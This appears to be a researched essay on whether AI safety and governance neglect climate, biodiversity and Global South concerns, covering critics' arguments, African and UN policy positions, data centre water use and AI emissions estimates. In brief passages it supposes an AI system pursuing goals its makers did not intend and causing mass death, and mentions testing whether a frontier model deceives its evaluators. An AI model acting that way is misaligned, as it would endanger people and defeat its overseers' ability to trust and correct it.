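# Do AI safety and governance neglect climate, biodiversity and the Global South, and should priorities shift?

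## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of it concerns highly capable models. A typical project checks whether an unreleased model would help a user break into a computer network. AI governance is the wider set of laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. These institutions include the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews the evidence on AI's effects for governments. Critics say that both fields concentrate on what powerful models might do and overlook harm to the climate, to other species and to people in poorer countries. This criticism combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, and authors define its terms differently.

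### Capability, deployment and footprint

Capability risk is the risk of harm from what a highly capable model can do, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Biological weapons are the standard example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that governments launched after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

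Deployment risk is harm that comes from who uses a system, where, and how. It can arise even if the model passes its safety tests. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, gives the example of a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested it in. The computer scientist Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, describes a case that could happen in any country, in which an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons that track her race or gender and gives no explanation, so she has no evidence for a complaint. Ordinary safety testing would probably miss both cases because, as *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out, most evaluations test a model without regard to who is using it or for what. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already explained that this falls short because people experience the harm outside the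 test. The harm can also come from a combination of model, user and institution that no test of the model alone includes.

The water that a data centre evaporates fits neither definition, because it doesn't depend on what the model can do or who is using it. It belongs to AI's environmental footprint, which is the energy, water, land and minerals that building and running AI uses, and the emissions and waste it produces. The complaint that safety work ignores deployment is therefore different from the complaint that it ignores the environment, though the same people often make both.

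People disagree about whether any of this counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. The harms they survey include those from the energy used to train large models. They also find that researchers who would probably accept this definition often do not apply it, and instead describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. On the broad definition, a field that ignores AI's environmental footprint is failing at its own job, whereas on a narrow definition limited to catastrophic risks, critics are asking it to take on a new job and need to explain why this field should do it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask only that people weigh each effort on its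 merits, so capability risk could still take priority.

"Global South" usually means the developing economies. UNCTAD's *Country classification*, which the UN's trade and development body uses for its statistics, defines these as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea) and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). Some authors prefer "Global Majority". The group includes China and Singapore as well as Malawi, so a statement about "the Global South" can be true of countries that import nearly all their AI but not of China, which builds some of the world's best models.

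### Where the complaint comes from

*Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, by Singh and Vale, is an early statement of the argument. It is an undated entry, with sources up to 2021, in a lexicon that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, assembled to offer alternatives to the usual vocabulary. Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, tend to judge whether a risk is existential by looking only at the hazard. Singh and Vale also consider how exposed a population is and how little it has to fall back on. They argue that AI already brings people in the South dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the ones those writers predict. Their examples are autonomous weapons in Libya and elsewhere, chatbots that replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste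 that AI hardware involves. They think that worrying about a far-off apocalypse distracts from these dangers, and that an agenda set largely in the North steers the limited research funding.

The argument's weak point is the word "equivalent". Singh and Vale estimate neither side of the comparison, and they reach equivalence partly by changing the measure from the survival of humanity to that of particular populations. A reader can accept this change and still want estimates for both sides.

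In a 2023 article in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson observed that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes as one that places AI's risks in the context of the broader systems around the technology. Their demand concerns who sets the terms of AI safety and isn't specific to climate or poorer countries, but critics focused on the environment or the Global South could readily take it up.

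When Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, The Next Web (2023) reported critics' objection that a programme devoted to "frontier" systems, the most capable ones, distracted from more pressing concerns. The signatories of Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* told the prime minister that his summit had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. Sebastián Lehuedé, a Cambridge researcher writing on a London School of Economics blog, complained that the agenda covered only misuse and loss of control. He contrasted it with the situation in Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago in Chile, where residents were fighting a Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water a second in a severe drought. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* argued that the audits governments were planning could also cover environmental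 impact and labour conditions, and that an emphasis on frontier risks distracts from that use of them.

Climate became the focus of criticism after the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. In a Euronews opinion piece, *AI diplomacy ignores greatest existential risk of all*, Manuel Matos dos Santos accused the same companies of ignoring AI's effect on the planet. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes the same kind of complaint about anti-Black racism and supports it with an analysis of 69,290 research papers, whereas earlier critics mostly relied on examples.

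### The argument in premises

The critics rarely set their case out step by step. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises:

1. Attention: the agendas of AI safety and AI governance give little attention to climate, biodiversity and the Global South.
2. Size: the harms in these areas are large compared with capability risks.
3. Displacement: concern about capability risks takes attention or money away from these harms.
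4. Fit: the AI safety and governance field is well placed to reduce them.

Therefore the field's priorities should shift towards them.

The conclusion depends on the attention premise, because a field that already does enough has no reason to do more. It also depends on fit, because a large harm that everyone ignores gives somebody a reason to act, but it gives AI safety researchers in particular a reason only if they can do something useful about it.

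The size premise supports the argument less than it seems to. One harm may be larger than another in total while the next million dollars still does more good on the smaller one, because nobody knows how to make progress on the larger. Someone with a fixed budget therefore needs to compare marginal value, the good that the next unit of money or work would do. A shift in priorities is justified only if the next researcher would do more good on, say, electronic waste than on the capability risk she would otherwise study. The total size of a harm is evidence of marginal value, sometimes good evidence, but doesn't establish it. If a new funder will pay only for environmental work, capability research loses nothing, so the environmental work only has to be worth its cost.

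The conclusion does not depend on the displacement premise. Even if no funder ever cut a climate grant to pay for research on controlling advanced AI, and no journalist ever dropped a story about a drought to write about superintelligence, testing medical translation in Hausa might still be the best use of an evaluator's next month. The weaker argument, which omits displacement, relies only on attention, fit and size at the margin. It holds whether attention is low because of funders' tastes, ignorance or something else.

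The public debate is mostly about displacement. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk produces certain effects, such as more hype and investment and a policy debate dominated by technology executives. Its second is that if such talk produces those effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. They judge the argument largely unsupported, while granting that some trade-offs may exist. The argument's conclusion only describes what such talk does, so a critic who established it would still have to show that the neglected harms deserve the field's effort. The weaker argument would remain available even if the Distraction Argument failed completely.

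Whether displacement occurs affects who is to blame and what would help. If fear of advanced AI drains money from other problems, reducing that fear would by itself help with them. If it does not, talking less about catastrophe would not help people who live near a data centre. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, suggest how displacement could happen. When even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a practically unlimited number of future people, the product outweighs any harm limited to the present. That reasoning could well displace present concerns in the mind of someone who accepts it, but how many funders and officials accept it and act on it is an empirical question.

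Each of the four premises could also be true for climate but false for biodiversity or the Global South, so the argument really contains twelve claims. Fit looks more promising for model failures in untested languages than for power grid emissions, because many safety researchers evaluate models for a living.

### What the critics ask for

"Priorities should shift" can mean at least three things. The most direct is a request to reduce the harm AI itself does. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), for example, calls for binding reporting obligations, public disclosure and enforceable standards on AI's environmental impact. It also cites a civil society appeal, made before the 2025 Paris summit, to keep AI within planetary boundaries (the limits beyond which human pressure destabilises the Earth's natural systems).

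Other critics want AI used to address environmental or social problems, whoever caused them. *Position* (2026), a paper on "planet-centered" AI, observes that environmental applications rely heavily on satellite imagery, while processes harder to see, such as soil health and the interactions between species, get little study. AI's own footprint is almost irrelevant to this request, because soil would be worth modelling even if data centres used no resources. The request depends on whether AI can help, and the people best able to find out may be ecologists and machine-learning engineers with no connection to AI safety.

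The broadest request is to move people and money out of AI work altogether and into climate, nature or poverty in general, as when a donor switches a grant from AI safety research to malaria nets. This request doesn't assume that safety researchers are suited to the new work. If they turned out to be useless at reducing poverty, that would be a reason not to ask them to try, but it wouldn't weaken the case for giving the money to someone else. However, the donor has to compare AI safety with every other cause, and evidence that AI harms the climate hardly helps with that comparison.

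Writers easily move between these requests. In the Euronews piece, Matos dos Santos wants an international body to monitor technology companies' emissions and, a few lines away, incentives to use AI for clean energy. Both may be good ideas, but evidence for one does not support the other.

### What "neglect" means

The word "neglect" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a problem gets little attention in absolute terms (few papers, few laws, little money), little attention relative to the harm it causes, or so little attention that more work on it would do an unusual amount of good. Whether data centre water use is neglected depends heavily on which meaning is used.

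Judging by the number of news stories and policies, data centres' water use is not neglected. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) found around 8,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water in 2021, more than 24,000 in 2025, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. American legislators and officials have introduced over 120 policies on the subject since January 2025. But whether a topic is neglected depends on whose attention is counted. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 review to risks at the frontier of AI capability, so they left out environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. The UN panel's preliminary report includes them, according to UN News (2026).

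Whether the attention is proportionate to the harm depends on whether the harm is measured nationally or locally. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) project that if data centres go on using water as intensively as in 2024, they will account for roughly 0.6 to 1.1% of what American public water systems withdraw in 2030. Against that national share, 50,000 stories in six months looks ample. Local strain can be much greater, because a data centre that cools by evaporation draws most heavily on the hottest days, when its use often reaches six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten, and a small utility has to build for that peak. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority answered, "we just don't have the water". *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts 43% of the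 world's data centres in areas of high water stress. Any ratio of attention to harm will be imprecise, since Masanet shows that differences in study design alone can change an American estimate about 24-fold.

At the margin, some of the work still looks badly neglected. Operators rarely disclose their peak water demand, and it can't be seen in the annual totals they publish. Han and colleagues therefore recommend that operators report peak use. This would probably cost very little compared with the new water capacity they expect data centres to need by 2030, which they value at around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion with high growth. No one has measured the value of such reporting, so this is a judgement, though a fairly safe one. More coverage of the usual kind would add much less. For example, the Euronews piece put the water that cools data centres at 1.1 quadrillion gallons a year,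 about a thousand times the 4.2 billion cubic metres at the low end of a 2027 forecast that Lehuedé had quoted a few months earlier.

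## What people and governments in the Global South ask for

People and governments in the Global South disagree about what they want from AI policy. Some researchers want safety work to cover the harm AI does once a hospital, bank or ministry in a poorer country adopts it. Many governments talk mainly about access to the technology and the growth they expect from it. Other researchers think highly capable AI threatens poorer countries more than rich ones and want their governments to act now. Campaign groups object to how few companies own the technology. These positions overlap, but money spent on one often does nothing for another, and some of the demands conflict.

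### Harm where institutions use AI

Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to develop Kenya's AI policy, argues for putting deployment risk first. She grants that the dangers safety institutes test for, such as help with biological weapons, deserve serious attention, but she objects that the usual remedies assume working institutions. A company's transparency report is useful when a regulator can investigate, a journalist can write about it and an injured customer can sue, but it changes very little where courts and regulators are weak. A law that sorts AI systems into tiers of risk depends on the same institutions.

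Her examples include digital identity programmes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse and credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of finance. She calls such harms existential for the people who suffer them but, like Singh and Vale, doesn't estimate their size.

Language failures are the easiest part of her argument to check. She reports that the UN's scientific panel described machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records another example, from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. The phrase some local languages use when a pregnant woman's waters break translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. A tester who speaks the language could find mistakes like these fairly cheaply. Covering every language is difficult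 because Africa alone has more than 2,000 documented languages, and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50.

AI testers can do less about the examples involving credit and welfare. If a welfare office offers no appeal, a better model will make fewer mistakes, but the people harmed by those that remain will still have no remedy, and the office could treat them just as badly with paper forms. Giving them a remedy requires a change in administrative law. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 countries could hardly each build one. The institute would probably help most with languages.

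Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, also call for an African institute. Their plan includes tests in at least 25 African languages, an early warning system, public education about AI, a yearly African Union forum on safety and security, and policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable first. Only 26.8% of the states they had measurements for showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. They include environmental and existential risks in their definition of AI safety, so their agenda doesn't require choosing between addressing present harms and addressing risks from advanced systems.

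### Access and growth

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his speech and others from governments outside China and the Western AI powers.

There is a serious argument that the same cautious rule can do much more harm in Niger than in Norway. Delaying an imperfect diagnostic tool does little harm where patients can already see a doctor, but elsewhere the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. Delay also puts latecomers at a greater disadvantage, because the countries that already have strong models keep their lead while everyone waits.

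But governments that put growth first disagree about regulation. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his government took calls to slow frontier development seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and offered limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. India said each nation has the right to develop its own models, and Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa connected AI to the minerals they produce. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a research body that developing countries set up, asks for compatible national rules instead of uniform ones, and for poorer countries to help design safety approaches and evaluations. Only Milei's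 speech, and perhaps Shettima's, seems to reject safety work.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reply that safety makes growth last. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. They also credit the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, partly to users' trust in its security. They equate $4.12 billion of cybercrime losses in 2021 with 10% of African GDP, which can't be right because the continent's output is in the trillions. The Costa Rican case does show that weak security can seriously damage a small economy. But it supports spending on ordinary cybersecurity more directly than spending on tests of whether a frontier model deceives its evaluators, and a finance minister could fund the first without the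 second.

### Advanced AI as a problem for poorer countries

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that such a refusal would be a mistake. They expect highly capable AI, which they define as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at or above human level, to worsen weaknesses that many poorer countries already have.

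Their economic argument starts with how these countries have tried to grow, by selling cheap labour through factories and, more recently, call centres and other online work. If AI does that work for less, companies in rich countries have a reason to bring it home. Poorer countries' exports then fall, and the gains from automation go mainly to the countries that build and run the AI. Workers in rich countries may lose their jobs too, but those countries' exports depend less on cheap labour.

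Abungu and colleagues see a similar pattern in war and politics. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and outside powers already face accusations of supplying drones to the warring sides in Sudan. They expect suppliers to pass on more autonomous weapons in the same way. Cheap, continuous surveillance would help any authoritarian government, and many countries lack the courts and data protection laws that might restrain such a government. People in several large developing countries also trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Models trained mostly on Western text and feedback could further marginalise other cultures. The last danger they describe is that an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend could cause mass death, possibly extinction.

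Five of these six dangers depend on the kind of institutional and economic weakness that Orembo describes, so the two sides are closer than their labels suggest and differ mostly about when governments should act. Abungu and colleagues think that waiting for deployment is too late because people can reach a foreign model through a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. They want governments to appoint expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that press AI companies and Western governments while the systems are still in development. Extinction is a weaker reason for a specifically Southern policy because it would kill people everywhere, though dying from a technology that others built and profited from would be an added injustice. Abungu and colleagues don't estimate the probability or size of any of the six dangers, so their paper gives governments reasons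 to investigate them but little basis for ranking them.

Even small states may be able to influence frontier AI. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), an earlier paper from the African AI safety research programme ILINA, observes that most work on governing catastrophic risk concentrates on the United States, China and Europe. It names India, Singapore and Brazil as countries that could matter more than people assume. They might host the data centres where companies train dangerous models, or the workers who rate a model's answers so that developers can train it on human preferences. Local developers might modify an openly released model into a riskier one. Developing countries have also shaped international rules before, on climate and on drug patents.

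Each of these levers works only under certain conditions. The workers, for instance, have leverage only as long as companies need human ratings. The argument is persuasive for India but much less so for Mauritania, which would have to work through a coalition. The paper also asks what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development, and compares this with the older belief that cutting carbon would hold back growth. Shettima's speech three years later suggests this was a good question.

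### Changing who owns AI

In July 2026 two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement addressed to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to CADE, they have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively. The statement, published in full by CIPESA (2026), a digital policy organisation for East and Southern Africa, begins with ownership. The coalitions say that a few American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of AI data centre capacity, while people in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water and have no say in the result. Neither better testing nor wider access would change this. A country that gains access to a foreign model becomes a customer of the company that owns it.

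The coalitions therefore ask governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which all countries share a duty, but those with more resources and more responsibility for the problem do more. In AI this would mean international funding for infrastructure and models that people in the South run themselves. The coalitions also want a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations, rights for communities over the reuse of their data, and a public computing facility modelled on CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. They want a worldwide moratorium on selling or using systems that gravely threaten human rights, including remote biometric recognition and AI-driven autonomous weapons, until those systems are under control.

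The climate analogy is hard to apply in practice because AI's harms have no common unit, whereas negotiators can divide responsibility for warming by counting emissions in tonnes. The coalitions' aims also conflict in places. A public computing facility would use energy and water, but the statement calls for respect for planetary boundaries without discussing how large such a facility could be. The environment is still more prominent here than in the other three positions, though none of the five headline demands specifically addresses carbon emissions or other species.

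### What African governments put in writing

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined what African governments emphasise. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They graded each country's material by hand on its tone, how much it stressed development and how prominently it dealt with safety.

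All fourteen sets of strategy documents got the top grade for development. Iluobe and Selvan open with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." On risk, the documents mostly discussed disinformation, privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little on what they call structural safety, which covers the concentration of power, democratic erosion, dependence on foreign technology and the risks of increasingly capable systems.

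Their safety grades are more mixed than suggested by their conclusion that governments pay safety comparatively little attention. Seven of the fourteen strategies score high or medium-high, one scores medium and six score low. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium-high, but its leaders' speeches score low. Speeches from Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda also score below those countries' strategies, perhaps because politicians who want investment seldom dwell on risks. The grades also depend on how topics are sorted. Kenya's strategy, for example, discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms, which sounds much like concern about concentrated power.

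The evidence is also thin. The sample includes only occasions when AI was the main subject, and Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language. They don't report checking whether a second reader would give the same grades. Without a comparison group from another region, the study can't establish whether African governments are unusual, and they acknowledge that the preference for adoption is not unique to Africa. The near-absence of advanced AI is probably the firmest finding, since it doesn't depend on fine distinctions between grades.

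Iluobe and Selvan conclude that these governments underrate safety. They consider another explanation, that a government short of clinics and electricity is right to assign its few experts to those first, and give two replies. The first is that the most important AI risks for Africa, such as disinformation and the misuse of surveillance, are already present, so safety shouldn't wait. The second is that the choice between safety and growth results partly from politics and lobbying by technology companies.

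The first reply is correct, but it mainly supports attention to near-term harm, which the governments already focus on, and does little to show that Zambia should work on advanced systems. For the second, they cite research on how large technology companies influence policy, but they don't trace that influence in the documents they graded. Their argument about timing is better. Countries and companies are writing the standards now, and a government that joins in ten years may have to accept them.

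The grades allow a rough test of whether safety is a luxury good, in which case richer countries should score higher. The strategies of Egypt and South Africa, among the richer countries in the sample, score low and medium, while those of Ethiopia and Rwanda, among the poorest, score medium-high. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the question, and budgets would be a better test, because writing about safety costs far less than hiring inspectors. On present evidence, scarcity explains why a small government does not build its own frontier testing laboratory, but it is a poor reason not to join a shared one, which would cost each member much less.

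### Who takes part

The figure usually cited for exclusion from AI governance is 118 countries. It spread in April 2025, when UNCTAD released its Technology and Innovation Report and UN Geneva (2025) described these countries as missing from AI governance discussions altogether. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), the chapter behind the figure, credits it to the UN's AI Advisory Body in 2024 and defines it more narrowly, as the number of countries that were party to none of seven initiatives: the OECD and G20 principles, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the Council of Europe's treaty. Some of these initiatives come from groups that most countries cannot join.

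The figure of 118 no longer describes who attends. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries at the UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the number at nearly 170. The UN has 193 members, so even on the lower count only about 30 can have been absent, and most of the 118 countries must have attended.

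Membership of the bodies that test frontier models is much narrower. The international network of these institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name, has ten members, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). Kenya is the only African member. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, calls it the only member from the Global South, which is true only if Singapore, also a member, is not counted as part of the Global South. No African country had a dedicated safety institute when Segun and colleagues surveyed the continent in 2025, so Kenya joined the network without one. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported models.

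Researchers have begun to organise separately. Groups including Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February 2026. Its first projects are multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, advice for governments that buy AI, evaluation methods that cover effects on jobs, and assessments of AI in health care. The advice for governments may be the most useful, because a government that can't regulate a foreign company can still refuse to sign a contract until someone has tested the system in the languages its citizens speak. According to Digital Watch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre said at the launch that several such networks were starting at once and urged them not to compete.

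### Whether a seat changes the agenda

The evidence from Geneva is mixed. The organisers framed the safety session around making national rules compatible, which left little room to discuss what safety should mean. Orembo recounts that delegates from the South raised the question anyway. A Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards. Costa Rica's science minister observed that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

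The outcome differed from that of Bletchley Park, where the agenda was misuse and loss of control. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converge: AI's promise for development, gaps in computing power and skills, human rights with particular attention to children, and international cooperation. Neither loss of control nor the environment is among them. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked for AI's environmental footprint to be named explicitly at the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

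A wider membership probably changes what people talk about, although development was part of the UN's mandate from the start. It is less clear whether it changes what anyone does, since the summary commits no one to pay for anything. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access is the theme most likely to produce commitments. Commitments on access would suit governments that put growth first, but would do much less for people harmed by a badly tested system.

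Those people can't always rely on their governments to speak for them. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Uruguay delivered that statement (G77 and China, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026), but its own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law. A bloc tends to leave out what its members disagree about. Some governments also run the systems that their citizens fear. Segun and colleagues describe activists' worries about facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and in Uganda, where police say the cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Such a government can sincerely demand a fairer share of computing power and still not want the moratorium on biometric recognition that the civil society coalitions want.

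Campaigners and researchers have no electoral mandate either. Several of the writers who urge poorer countries to take advanced AI seriously work with safety organisations or universities in Britain and the United States. Their view may still be right, but it is weak evidence of what most people in those countries want. The coalitions behind the civil society read-out concede that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented in Geneva, and they ask the UN to help participants from the South get visas.

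Public opinion looks closer to the governments' optimism. In a 2023 survey that UNCTAD reproduces, fewer than 40% of Indian respondents said they did not trust that companies using AI would protect their data, compared with about two thirds of Americans. But online polls cannot reach the 2.2 billion people without internet access, whom a digital identity or welfare system can still exclude.

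## Climate: what AI emits and what it might save

The critics' premise about size is easier to test for climate than for credit scoring or surveillance, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Building and running the computers behind AI adds to emissions, while AI that helps a factory or power grid waste less energy may reduce them. Researchers can estimate the added emissions fairly well from electricity use, but the savings are much harder to estimate and could be larger.

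### From chip factory to scrap

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German computer science society Gesellschaft für Informatik, describes the environmental harm AI hardware causes over its life. Mining the metals mainly harms ecosystems. Chip factories then put each wafer through more than 1,000 steps, using electricity that often comes from fossil fuels. They also etch circuits with fluorinated gases, which trap far more heat than CO2 and can make up 80 to 90% of a factory's direct emissions. Google estimated that manufacturing and transporting each of its own AI chips emits 208 to 585 kg of CO2-equivalent (the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted). Emissions from making a chip nearly doubled between a 2020 model and a 2024 one, largely because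 newer chips need more memory. No outside auditor has checked these figures, and Schön and colleagues found no equivalent from the makers of GPUs, the processors that most AI companies use.

Data center construction contributes less, at under 5% of emissions for the Google chips and under 1% for a model from the French company Mistral.

To train a model, a company runs a large cluster of processors for a long period while the model adjusts its internal numbers to fit the data. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, researchers counted 24.7 tonnes from the electricity used for computation alone, and 50.5 tonnes when they included idle machines and hardware manufacture. Both models are old, and the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year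 since 2016, so a current run probably emits far more, but companies rarely publish the numbers.

Daily use of AI now causes more emissions than training. Each request needs little computation, but there are billions a day. Mistral counted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent from training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months. Making the hardware accounted for 11% of that total.

Operators often scrap servers that still work, and some shred them to protect the data. Generative AI may add an estimated 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total between 2020 and 2030, while all sources together produce 62 million tonnes every year. Recyclers formally collected only 22.3% of the world's electronic waste in 2022. This waste is much more a problem of toxic materials and lost metals than of climate.

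### From electricity to emissions

Electricity figures usually come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects about 950 TWh, or around 3%, in 2030. Data centres also host websites, company databases and video streaming, so AI accounts for only part of this. Centres built mainly for AI should use around 465 TWh in 2030, about half the total and a little over three times as much as in 2025. That implies they used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, just under a third of the total. These shares only approximate AI's electricity use because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

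The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the same research, reports growth of 17% in 2025 for all data centres and 50% for those focused on AI. Satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the largest AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. The very large data centres planned in the Middle East add up to about ten times the region's installed capacity, according to the IEA, which used 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

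But plans are a poor guide to what companies will build. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked for more than 230 gigawatts (GW) of grid connections, while the state's record peak demand was 85 GW. Shortages of memory chips, transformers and gas turbines are slowing construction, which is why the IEA's projection for 2030 has hardly changed in a year. The agency's scenarios diverge much more after 2030.

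Emissions from electricity equal the amount used times the CO2 that power plants release per kilowatt-hour. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, one terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) causes 0.4 million tonnes of emissions. The 0.4 kg figure is rounded but reasonable. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives an earlier IEA estimate of 180 million tonnes from data centres, which were then using about 415 TWh, or 0.43 kg per kilowatt-hour. GPT-3's training also works out at 0.43 kg. The Star's article puts world emissions in 2024 at 41.6 billion tonnes.

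| What is counted | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 at 0.4 kg per kWh (million tonnes) | Share of 2024 world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused centres, 2025 | 150 | 60 | 0.14% |
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 194 | 0.47% |
| AI-focused centres, 2030 | 465 | 186 | 0.45% |
| All data centres, 2030 | 950 | 380 | 0.91% |

A low estimate of AI's present share is therefore about 0.14%. A high estimate attributes all data centre emissions to AI and assumes that making the hardware accounts for 22% of the total, as it did for BLOOM. That gives about 250 million tonnes, or 0.6%. The same method gives a range of 0.45 to 1.2% for 2030, though this is probably too high because power grids are getting cleaner. The IEA expects data centre emissions to reach only about 350 million tonnes in 2035, even with demand still rising. The calculation could also be too low in places because it uses average emissions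 per kilowatt-hour. If a new data centre keeps a coal plant open that would otherwise have closed, the extra emissions per kilowatt-hour are more than twice that average.

### Small queries and a growing total

A person who stops asking chatbots short questions will do almost nothing for the climate. In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and OpenAI gave an average of 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which at 0.34 Wh each comes to 0.31 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres use. The IEA assumed 10 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each and still got only 3.6 TWh a year.

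But these numbers describe the lightest use of AI. Gemini's figure is a median for text prompts, so a few very long prompts could consume most of the energy without changing it. Making a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating a short text, and so can running an agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps on its own. For one open model, the IEA estimates that a short answer takes about 0.05 Wh, while an agent that makes four to six calls to the model and reasons at length before each answer takes about 50 Wh. The second number is an extrapolation from the first and shows only the order of magnitude, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would leave the agent using far more energy.

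Total energy use can therefore grow even as each operation uses less energy. Suppose the energy needed for a given amount of text falls tenfold in a year, about the recent pace, while one request in ten changes from a short answer to an agent's task that needs a thousand times as much computing. The average request then uses about ten times as much energy as before, even with no new users.

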